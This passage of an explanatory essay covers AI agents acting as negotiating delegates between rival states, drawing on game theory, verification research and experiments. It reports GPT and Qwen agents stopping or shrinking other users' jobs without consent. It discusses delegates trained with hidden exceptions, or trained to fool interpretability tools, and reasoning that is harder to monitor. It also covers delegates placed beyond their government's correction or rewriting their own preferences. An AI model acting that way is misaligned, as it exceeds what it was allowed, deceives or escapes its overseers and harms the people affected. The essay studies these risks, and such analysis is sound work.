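| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the group bookings, one shared agent honoured a user's request about twice as often as separate agents did. Much of the trouble arose because the agent placing the order did not yet have the request in its working memory when it committed the group, even though the request had been sent to it in at least 94% of cases. With the computing budget, some behaviour was closer to aggression. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

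Rival states are unlikely to accept one shared agent, so the results from separate agents are more useful here. When the software blocked any final order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers just ran them again. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the score of Opus 5's separate agents to 95%, above the shared agent's score. Much of the loss therefore came from poor procedure, which two hostile governments could perhaps agree to improve, though they would have less reason than the clinic's patients to follow it afterwards.

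### When talk costs nothing

Before these experiments, the usual test for AI negotiators was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form non-binding alliances. In 2022, Meta's Cicero system scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. Its messages were *cheap talk*, meaning that players could send them without penalty and nobody was bound by them. Cheap talk can help allies who want the same thing to coordinate, but it reveals much less between rivals because they have reason to bluff.

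The main objection to relying on quick, easy negotiation is that long talks and difficult summits were informative partly because they were burdensome. In the earlier example, B is equally likely to be tough or weak, war is worth 0.35 to a tough B and 0.15 to a weak one, and A takes a gamble that leads to war half the time. A could instead offer B 0.2 of the land now or 0.4 after a ten-week standoff, with armies mobilised and trade stopped. Suppose the standoff lowers the value of the later offer by 0.02 for a tough B and 0.3 for a weak B. A tough B waits and ends up with 0.38. A weak B takes the 0.2, since waiting would leave it with 0.1. If A keeps its word, there is no war, and A does slightly better than by gambling as long as the standoff harms it little.

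If delegates let the two sides wait comfortably, with trade continuing and soldiers at home, both types of B will hold out for 0.4 and A won't be able to tell which type it faces. A may then go back to gambling. States could still show resolve by mobilising or imposing embargoes, since AI makes only the talking easier, but mobilising is more dangerous than sitting through a tiring summit.

Endless talks may make ultimatums less believable, which could favour peace. If A demands 0.85 and B refuses, A would rather ask for 0.65 than fight for 0.5. A weak B that knows a lower demand will follow has no reason to accept the first one. A may as well ask for 0.65 from the start, and then neither type of B fights. But A would do better if it could make its first demand final, so it has an incentive to find a way to do that.

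Constant bargaining also encourages each side to keep probing for the smallest share the other would accept. If B's delegate honestly said whether it would accept each split A proposed, A could find that share to within 1% of the land with seven well-chosen proposals. To hide its limit, the delegate will have to reject some splits that its principal would accept, and each of these refusals makes its real ones harder to recognise.

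A state can also decide to fight because of what it learns by probing. Powell describes how Britain and France made ever larger concessions in the 1930s, hoping to find one that would satisfy Hitler. By August 1939 the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way of accommodating him. Some concessions also strengthen the side that receives them and so lead to further demands. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights.

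Small risks also add up over constant exchanges, as they do over the many decisions of a long crisis. If one exchange in a million started a crisis, delegates that held a thousand exchanges a day would start a crisis about every three years.

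## Commitments a rival can verify

Easier negotiation doesn't help when both sides expect one of them to want to break the deal later. Suppose A and B dispute land that yields one unit of income this year and another next year, and they must divide each unit. The winner of a war this year takes both units. A would have a 0.8 chance of winning that war, but B is growing stronger, and by next year A's chance will fall to 0.3. War costs each side 0.1 units.

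If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If A keeps the peace, it gets at most one unit this year. Next year, a war over the remaining unit would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A, so B will offer only 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, and A attacks. Even if A could make all the offers next year, it would get at most 0.4 then, for a total of 1.4, because B would fight rather than give up more. A war that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later is a *preventive war*.

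War leaves A with 1.5 and B with 0.3, and destroys the other 0.2. If A took all of this year's unit and B could bind itself to give A between 0.5 and 0.7 of next year's, both would do better than by fighting. B would promise this today, but A knows that B could get away with giving only 0.2 next year.

Only a large shift in power has this effect. If A's chance fell no lower than 0.6, A could get as much from peace as from war without any promise. AI may make large shifts more common, since a new model could change a country's strength much faster than a shipbuilding programme can.

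### Programs that read each other

A government cannot show a rival its future intentions, but a rival might be able to check what a program will do, because the program's future behaviour depends on code that can be read today. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), the idea that a player can gain by making its choice depend on the other side's goes back at least to Schelling in 1956. Nigel Howard applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1971, but only one player at a time could set conditions in his games. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz let both players set conditions by having each submit a program that could read the other's code.

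In the arms race described earlier, each state gets 0.99 if both hold back, 0.01 if both arm and 1 if it arms alone. Suppose each state hands this decision to a program that can read the other's code. A's program holds back if B's code is identical to its own and arms otherwise. If B submits the same program, both hold back and each gets 0.99. If B submits anything else, A's program arms and B gets at most 0.01. Neither state can gain by changing its program, so restraint is stable even though they play only once. This is a *program equilibrium*, a stable outcome between programs that can condition their behaviour on each other's code.

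Mutual arming is still stable too. If B's program always arms, A can do no better than arm as well.

Exact matching is also brittle. One extra space would make two programs count as different, and rivals that built their delegates separately would never match. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version uses simulation instead. With a small probability, say 1%, the program holds back regardless of what the other does. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. If both states use it, A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on. Each step has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain averages about 100 steps. The last program in the chain holds back, and every program before it copies that choice. A rival that always arms can exploit the 1%, but it gets only about 0.02 on average instead of 0.99.

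In the dispute over the two years' income, B could submit a program that gives A 0.6 of next year's unit as long as A does not attack. If A believes the program, peace is worth 1.6 to A and 0.4 to B, and both prefer it to war. (The two programs must still avoid the incompatible commitments described earlier.)

### Disclosing only what a bargain needs

Readable code could also help with private information, but a state that opens itself to a rival may reveal more than is safe. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate this with a country that has a weak point. To put numbers on their example, suppose A would win a war with probability 0.4 if B's army is strong and 0.7 if it is weak, and A considers both equally likely. If fighting would leave each side worse off by the equivalent of 0.1 of the land, a strong B will give up as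 much as 0.5 of the land to avoid war, and a weak B as much as 0.8. A can expect 0.55 from demanding 0.8 and 0.5 from demanding 0.5, which B would accept either way. A therefore demands 0.8, which leads to war whenever B is strong.

A strong B could avoid this war by letting inspectors assess its army, but they would also learn which of two sites is B's weak point. A currently raids neither site, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong one than it would gain by hitting the right one. After an inspection, A would know which one to hit. Once B had proved its strength, A would offer it only 0.5, which is what B expects from war anyway, so any loss from a raid would make inspection worse than war. B therefore refuses the inspectors, and the war goes ahead.

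Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is *conditional disclosure*. B's program reveals B's secrets only if A's program has committed to use them in an agreed way, for example by never raiding the weak point and giving a strong B 0.55 of the land. A's program commits to this only if B's program will disclose the truth. A then gets 0.45 from a strong B and 0.8 from a weak one, or 0.625 on average. A strong B gets 0.55, a weak B gets the same 0.2 as before, and nobody fights.

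Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get by refusing and facing the others' punishment. This includes outcomes that waste nothing. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on bargaining doesn't apply, because it assumes that each side can lie about what it knows, whereas these programs can only prove the truth or stay silent.

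The code that A needs to read may also contain B's secrets. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both delegates in a sealed computing environment, where they can read each other completely but send out only the results that both have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send anything else, the environment deletes its contents. Both rivals would have to trust the environment. Di Giovanni and Clifton present the whole scheme as an ideal standard that no current institution or AI system can meet.

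### Proving which code is running

B could show A a peaceful program and run a different one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype, FlashProve, that deals with part of this problem. A provider first commits to one model by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The provider can then attach to each reply a proof that this exact model produced it. The proofs are *zero-knowledge*, meaning they reveal nothing about the model except that it produced the reply.

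Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team tested the system on a model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Checking one proof took about 17 seconds. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. That would be impractical for a chatbot with millions of users, but a government could easily do it for the few hundred messages that matter in a crisis. Anthropic does not guarantee that the published protocol, its formal proof and the running software all match. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs less computing because it checks samples of the computation instead of proving all of it.

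These proofs show which model wrote a message, but not that this model controls B's missiles or that B has no second model with different orders. To rule out a second model, A would need to know what all of B's AI hardware is doing.

Some modern chips can report which software they are running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted, points out that anyone relying on these reports must trust the chip's manufacturer, and that the chips have limited protection against physical tampering. A state that controls the data centre could exploit both weaknesses. Sensors that measure power use from outside are harder to fool in some ways, but they show only roughly what the chips are computing.

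*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system for rivals that trust none of each other's chips. Devices on the data centre's network cables record all the traffic, but the rival receives only fingerprints of the records. The rival later picks some records at random, and the owner must enter the originals into a sealed environment, which gives answers only in a form both sides agreed on beforehand. The fingerprints would reveal any change the owner made to the records in the meantime. Guards and cameras have to protect the equipment, because Cankaya does not expect seals and tamper-proof chips to stop a determined state.

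The system can deter a state from cheating secretly without making cheating impossible, as long as the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds what the state hopes to gain. Random checks are much better at catching violations that take many computations than those that take few. If each forbidden computation had a 1% chance of turning up in an audit, a state that ran 500 of them would have a more than 99% chance of being caught, but a state that ran just one would have only a 1% chance. Secretly training a new delegate takes an enormous number of computations, but ordering a surprise attack may take only one, and the audit would come too late to stop it anyway.

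False alarms are also a problem. A mismatch might mean B cheated, or that a cosmic ray changed a bit in memory. The agreement will soon collapse if A treats every mismatch as a violation, but if A accepts every excuse, B can pass off cheating as a malfunction. Cankaya thinks rivals should study the typical errors in advance and agree on a procedure for investigating them, but doesn't specify one.

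### Reading a promise inside a neural network

Once A knows it has the right model, it still has to work out what the model will do. Anyone can do this for Tennenholtz's program by reading its one rule, but a modern delegate consists of billions of numbers, and nobody wrote its rules.

Rivals could avoid the problem by running identical models and comparing fingerprints. But the same model can behave differently under different secret instructions, and a government is unlikely to trust its rival's model with its security.

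A's real worry is a hidden exception. B has a motive to train its delegate to keep every promise until it receives a certain signal, so A needs evidence that no such exception exists. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, an essay by the researcher Neel Nanda, argues that rigorously proving the absence of a deceptive mechanism seems extremely hard, because the researchers may simply have missed it. (*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside AI models.)

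Two leading interpretability teams have given up full understanding of neural networks as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) described Google DeepMind's change of strategy in December 2025. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had moved towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

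A delegate's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A rival that relied on reading B's reasoning would therefore miss more of it.

Partial methods have improved. For instance, Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Such tools may catch many problems, but Anthropic's researchers use them on models they trained themselves. B could train its delegate against copies of A's tools until the delegate learned to fool them.

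B may do better to enforce its promise outside the network, by putting a short conventional program between its delegate and its armed forces. The program would block any order to move troops across a certain line. People can read such a program and prove mathematically what it does. This works for promises about things that a simple program can measure, such as positions, dates and payments. A promise not to "provoke" or "threaten" A requires judgement, and if a neural network supplies that judgement, A again has to verify a neural network.

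### What inspectors learn

States might not use even a perfect inspection method. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe that arms races are wasteful in the same way as wars, yet states seldom agree to limit them. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating. But a state could remove its rival's fear by allowing inspections, so it must have some reason not to.

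Their answer is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must be thorough enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side prefers to attack. In the original border dispute, B can count on at least 0.3 by keeping its bases closed, so it will not give A more than 0.7 for peace while the bases are open. If inspections raised A's chance of winning above 0.8, war would be worth more than 0.7 to A and no agreement could last. No level of inspection is acceptable if catching cheating requires revealing that much.

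Iraq is the clearest of their cases. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American analysts knew that Iraq was good at hiding weapons, so a lack of direct evidence did little to reassure them. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

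Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Coe and Vaynman find similar concerns in nearly every Cold War negotiation. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block an agreement mainly because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous to accept.

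By this reasoning, AI delegates should be among the hardest things to inspect. Coe and Vaynman expect more intrusive inspections for capabilities that are small, quick to deploy or similar to civilian technology, and AI models are all three. Inspecting a delegate could also reveal B's secrets, because a rival that could read the delegate might learn the smallest share B would accept and which false signals would mislead the delegate.

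But Coe and Vaynman also prove that without the trade-off, rivals would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Zero-knowledge proofs and sealed environments are meant to remove the trade-off by revealing the answer to one question and nothing else. If they work, rivalry through AI delegates would have an advantage over human rivalry, since a human inspector cannot visit a base and see only what the treaty covers. So far the methods are most advanced for proving which model produced a reply, which is much less than most treaties would need.

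### Binding the principal as well

If B's government orders its delegate next year to offer A only 0.2, the delegate will obey because it is faithful. If its code prevents this, the government can replace it. Tennenholtz's players can't do this, because their programs act once and then the game ends. In a long rivalry the government can still change its mind, so a faithful delegate's promise is no firmer than its government's.

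B could put down a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks its promise. If B has promised A 0.6 of next year's income, it gains 0.4 by offering 0.2 instead, so the deposit must be worth more than 0.4 to deter it. Proofs of what B's delegate offered could help the deposit's holder decide whether B had kept its promise. But B gets nothing from the land this year and would have to find the money elsewhere. The holder must also be able to resist pressure from B next year, when B is stronger. No deposit will be large enough if the stake is a state's survival.

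B could also give up the power to replace its delegate, at least until the promise falls due. The delegate would then serve the interests that B's government had when it made the promise, even against the government's later orders. This stretches the meaning of "faithful", and, as with automated retaliation, nobody could correct a mistake. B would also find it hard to prove to A that it had given up this power. B's soldiers guard the computers, and A would have to believe that those soldiers would refuse their own government's order to unplug the delegate.

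Shared control would be somewhat easier to verify. A and B could host, in a third country, the system that carries out their agreement and require both governments' consent to any change. But B could leave the arrangement unless its army needed the system to operate, in which case B would have given up much of its independence.

It may be easier for B to promise not to become so strong. A would then need to watch B's forces, but would not have to know what B's delegate or government intended. If B began to build up, A would find out while A's chance of winning was still close to 0.8. B would have little reason to try because it would know this. Coe and Vaynman cite a result by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that wars to prevent arming can happen only when a rival cannot fully observe the decision to arm.

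Rivals sometimes accept such limits. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification.

Limits on training AI may be easier to monitor than limits on using it. Training the largest models takes big data centres that are hard to hide, whereas a state can copy a finished model onto many smaller computers. If B gained most of its new strength by copying a model it already had, the build-up might take only days, and A would have to detect and respond to it in that time.

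## Automated threats and the choice of a tougher delegate

A government that can bind its delegate to a promise can also bind it to a threat. Suppose B could prove that nobody, including its own government, could overrule its delegate. A would then believe the delegate's promise to share next year's income. But A would also have to believe the delegate's threat to start a war unless A handed over all of that income.

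Theorists often study such threats with the game of *chicken*, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Let A and B each send troops towards the same mountain pass. Each can dare, by marching on, or swerve, by turning back. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with A's first:

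| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A does best to dare if it expects B to swerve, and to swerve if it expects B to dare. Suppose A visibly loses the ability to turn back. B then gets −9 if it dares and 1 if it swerves, so it swerves and A gets 5. A wins because it has fewer options. If both sides give up the ability to turn back at the same moment, both get −9.

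Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives a peaceful example. A buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A seller who sees the bet can do no better than accept $16,000, unless they can persuade the third party to cancel the bet for a small sum. An unbending delegate has the same weakness, because B's envoys will stop arguing with A's delegate and go to whoever can still change its instructions.

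### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

Some threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would ruin the side that made them. If B threatens a nuclear attack over a mountain pass, and A has a *second-strike capability* (it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack), B would destroy itself by carrying out the threat, so A has good reason to think B is bluffing.

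Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". Two climbers are roped together on a cliff, and the first wants something from the second. A threat to jump is not believable because both would die. But if the first climber moves closer to the edge, the danger of a slip rises for both, and the second may give in. This is *brinkmanship*, putting pressure on a rival by raising the shared risk of a disaster neither side wants.

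The risk doesn't have to be very high. Suppose B gets 1 by turning back now, or 5 if it marches on and A gives way. If marching on also carries a risk *r* of the collision that costs each side 9, B will turn back once

5(1 − *r*) − 9*r* < 1,

which means when *r* is above 2/7, or about 29%. Of course, A runs the same risk, so the contest goes to whichever side will tolerate more of it.

Among humans, much of this risk comes from things leaders can't fully control, such as frightened officers and stray aircraft. Delegates that firmly controlled their forces would remove some of this risk and some of the pressure it creates. A state that wanted to restore that pressure would have to add risk deliberately, for example by programming its missiles to launch with a 30% probability if B crossed a line.

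The Soviet Union built something partly like this. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes its Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, which may still exist in some form. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

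Dead Hand was built to guarantee retaliation. The Soviet government kept it secret during the Cold War, so it can't have done much to frighten the Americans. It may have calmed Soviet leaders, who could wait out a doubtful warning if they trusted the system to retaliate after their deaths.

### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a state could use automation to take territory as well as to defend itself. Their British participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. In one version, Putin kept control of the launch decision. In the other, AI would launch automatically as soon as Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack. Both versions said that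 British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

| | 800 members of the public (2023) | About 1,060 members of the public (2024) | 117 members of parliament (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No |
| Did it make people less willing to cross Putin's line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

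In the first survey, automation raised strong opposition to crossing the line from 10.9% to 20% of participants. Participants in that survey were told explicitly that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The two later surveys omitted this statement because a real system might have an override.

The politicians' answers don't fit very well with the theory that automation makes people back down by making a launch seem more likely. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that their average estimate of that likelihood was 39.1% with automation and 38.5% without it, yet automation still made them more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. They admit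 that their results are somewhat inconsistent.

The effect on the politicians was also small. Automating the threat changed their support for crossing the line by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing a vague threat with an explicit nuclear one, still under Putin's control, changed it by 0.39 points. In the first public survey, between 42% and 47% of people supported crossing the line in either version. These results fit historical research by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear threats achieve much beyond self-defence.

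Participants also didn't have to work out whether the system existed, which would be a major problem in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that a state is unlikely to show its rival the source code, since the rival might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, a state also has reason to claim it has such a system when it doesn't. The methods for proving which program is running could make promises believable, and they might also let a blackmailer prove that its automated threat is real.

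### Sending someone tougher

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automated threats are believable because a computer doesn't care about the cost of a war unless its programmers make it care. A faithful delegate does care, because its government does. If the time came to carry out a ruinous threat, the delegate would look for a way out just as the government would, and the rival knows this.

Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose if it backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or be irrational or appear to be. A calm, loyal delegate would be bad at the last. A government that wants its rival to believe its threats may therefore prefer a delegate that does not share its preferences.

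Schelling noticed that people already choose agents in this way. An insurance company can threaten to sue over an accident more convincingly than a private motorist can, because the company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases. Economists call the deliberate choice of an agent with different goals *strategic delegation*.

Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analysed the choice of a tougher delegate for rival firms in 1987. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs each $10 a unit to make. The price starts at $40 and falls by $1 for every unit they sell between them. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 10 units and earns $100. Suppose A's owner visibly rewards its manager for sales as well as profit, so that the manager acts as if each unit cost only $4. A's output rises to 14 units, B's manager cuts back to 8, and A earns $112 to B's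 $64. If B's owner does the same, each firm makes 12 units and earns $72. Each owner does better with an aggressive manager whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither had one.

The border dispute has a similar trap. Suppose A and B usually settle in the middle of their bargaining range of 0.5 to 0.7, so that A gets 0.6. If A sends a delegate that ignores the cost of war, the range starts at 0.6 and its middle moves up to 0.65. If B does the same, 0.6 is the only settlement left. This is also what happens when both governments carelessly tell their delegates to win as much land as possible, but here they chose their delegates deliberately. A gets no more than it did at the start, and the smallest disagreement about who would win now means war.

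A tougher delegate helps A only if B knows what kind of delegate it faces. If A keeps its choice secret, B may offer 0.55, which A's government would have accepted, and end up at war. Toughness also helps only if the rival responds by giving way. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices, owners prefer less aggressive managers, because an aggressive price cut leads the rival to cut its price too. In an arms race, where B matches whatever A builds, A might do better with a delegate known for restraint.

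It is hard to say whether a tougher delegate is still faithful. A's government chose it and expects to do better because of it. But if the threat fails, the delegate will fight a war the government would rather avoid, and the plan works only if the government can't stop the delegate.

A delegate might even change its own preferences. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI can sometimes serve its present goals best by visibly replacing them. Suppose two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that had visibly made itself prefer no deal to a share below $80 would probably get $80, but two such agents would get nothing. A delegate that started with exactly its principal's preferences could therefore have good reason, given those preferences, to adopt different ones.

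### The race to commit first

If both sides can make commitments, each wants to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that agents who choose purely by expected consequences may therefore commit too early, sometimes with disastrous results.

Suppose each side at the mountain pass can secretly bind itself to march on, and the two compromise at 3 each if neither does. Let *k* be the probability that B has already bound itself. A then expects 5 − 14*k* from binding itself and 3 − 2*k* from staying flexible, so it should bind itself whenever *k* is below 1/6. That is most likely before a crisis or at its start, when A knows least about what B wants. B can reason in the same way. If each side ends up binding itself with probability 1/6, one crisis in 36 ends in a collision, even though neither side has made an error.

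Schelling described the same danger with negotiators who bargain by letter. Each letter binds its writer when signed but arrives later, so two incompatible final offers can cross in the post. Instant communication would prevent this accident. But Schelling also saw that a negotiator known to be out of reach has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter them. A delegate might therefore gain by refusing to read its rival's messages, which would end the constant negotiation that was supposed to keep the peace. Believing each other's threats doesn't necessarily help rivals either. In Payne's simulated crises, two copies of Claude that found each other highly credible used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn.

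A delegate can try to protect itself by committing never to give in to blackmail, but Miller and colleagues point out that blackmail is hard to define. If two people are dividing $100, one who will not accept less than $80 looks like a blackmailer, but one who asks for $50 does not. A café that refuses to serve a coffee until the customer pays is doing ordinary business. A delegate that defined blackmail too broadly would treat a reasonable demand as extortion and fight over it.

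Commitment races may be less dangerous if the commitments are slightly flexible. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post about superintelligent AI, originally argued that each side could resist pressure by not simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the proposal might prevent a small overlap between two commitments from causing a disaster.

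Suppose, for example, that A demands 0.65 of the land and B demands 0.4, as in the earlier case of incompatible commitments. Instead of fighting, each side could follow a simple rule and take only what the other's demand left over. A would then get 0.6, B would get 0.35 and 0.05 would go to waste. Both would do better than in a war, and neither could gain by demanding more, because its share would depend only on the other side's demand. But both delegates would need to adopt this rule before making their demands.

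### Making failed threats less harmful

Another approach is to expect delegates to threaten each other and reduce the damage when a threat fails. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could give his AI agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what he cares about. He might tell it to treat Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as her running the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. Her chance of getting her way is the same, and if the agent refuses, Bob's business is unharmed.

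Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test ways to make language models behave like this. Simply telling a model to adopt the goal worked much less well than further training or a three-step method. In the three-step method, the model detects a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This prevents the model from refusing just because it knows nobody will get hurt. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects.

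Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the burned money. Even then, both threats work equally well for her, so she might still threaten to run the advertisements unless the agent is slightly less willing to give in to that threat. The problem is worse between states, because B's government would be very tempted to overrule a delegate that was about to give up land to stop A from burning its own money.

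Surrogate goals are a special case of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the rules that leaves every side at least as well off, however they would have played the original game. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. If A and B each expect the other to swerve at the mountain pass, each expects to get 5 and will refuse a compromise that gives them 3 each. They need an improvement that doesn't depend on who would have won.

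Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution requires some extra value to share. Suppose B could also concede the whole pass, which would be worth 8 to A and nothing to B. B would never choose this, since swerving always gives it more. But A and B could bind themselves to play the game on paper, with each side writing down "dare" or "swerve", and then share the 8 according to the result:

| | B writes "dare" | B writes "swerve" |
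|---|---|---|
| **A writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **A writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Unless both write "dare", B concedes the pass and A pays B enough to produce these payoffs. If both write "dare", a random draw sends the troops into a real collision with probability 5/12, and otherwise both sides turn back and get 3 each. Each side's expected payoff when both write "dare" is therefore −2.

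Every payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so each side has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before and should make the same choice. No outcome is worse for either side than its counterpart in the real game, and seven in twelve collisions disappear. Making only the collisions milder would have worked less well, because it would have encouraged both sides to dare more often.

The main difficulty is that A and B must be able to commit in advance to the paper game, its payments and its random draw. Safe Pareto improvements can also be programs that renegotiate. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), delegates that can respond to each other's code replace a wasteful outcome with one that is better for both. This also requires commitments that the rival can verify, and rivals able to make such commitments could also use them to make threats.

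### Pledges to keep humans in control

Governments could instead agree not to build automatic launch systems. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz described this understanding as informal and called for a legally binding agreement among more nuclear powers.

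Schwartz and Horowitz expect that a ban would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. It would still make the consequences of getting caught worse, especially if each country also wrote it into domestic law. The ban would need careful wording, because a loose promise of human control might allow a system like Dead Hand, in which a human officer made the final decision.

A pledge also doesn't remove the reasons a state might want automation. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a strong motive to build something like Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states strengthen their ability to retaliate, which would make automation less tempting as a defence. This would not remove the motive of a state that wants to automate its threats so that it can seize a neighbour's land.

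## Machine speed and the time left to intervene

A pledge to keep humans in control does little good if a crisis is over before any human can act. Suppose A and B each answer the other's last move with one 20% stronger. After 20 answers, the latest move is about 38 times as strong as the first. This takes 20 days at one answer a day, but only 20 seconds at one a second.

If each answer is 20% weaker instead, the twentieth is only about 1% of the first action, and speed just ends the exchange sooner. So speed magnifies whatever tendency the response rules already have. It also takes away the time in which people could change those rules. If a government needs one minute to notice the exchange and order a halt, an exchange with one answer an hour will hardly have moved. At one answer a second, 60 more answers go by, which is enough to multiply the action by about 56,000. (Long before that,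 of course, one side would run out of things to fire.)

Whether the exchange grows depends on both sides' rules for responding. If A answers at 90% of the strength of B's last move and B answers at 120% of A's, each pair of answers multiplies the strength of the attacks by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the fighting grows despite A's restraint. Errors can also cause escalation when both sides intend to calm things down. If both mean to answer at 90% but overestimate each blow they suffer by a quarter, each answer is 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 times as strong as the last, and the fighting grows.

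### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has done much to popularise the fear of a *flash war*. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described it as one in which machines interact so fast that humans struggle to control the escalation. The name comes from stock-market "flash crashes" like the one in 2010. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too quickly, but battlefields have no such safeguard, as Scharre pointed out in a 2018 Foreign Policy article.

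Two purely defensive systems could start an exchange of fire. Suppose wind blows one of country B's patrol drones across the border into country A. A's system jams any drone that comes too close. B's system treats jamming as the likely start of an attack, so it switches on the radar that guides its missiles. A's system treats the radar as a sign that missiles are coming and destroys it, and B's system fires at A's launcher. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and both systems are doing what their governments asked.

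Neither government could easily have found this problem in advance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, warns that systems well tested individually could still cause a catastrophe together. A can test its system only against a guess at B's. If A answers at 90% and assumes B does too, every simulated exchange will die out, and A will conclude that its system is safe even if the real B answers at 120%.

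The two states could correct such guesses by exchanging software, but the code would show each side where the other is weak. A sealed computing environment, like the one proposed for conditional disclosure, might let them test their systems against each other in thousands of simulated crises without revealing the code. They would need to repeat the tests after every update.

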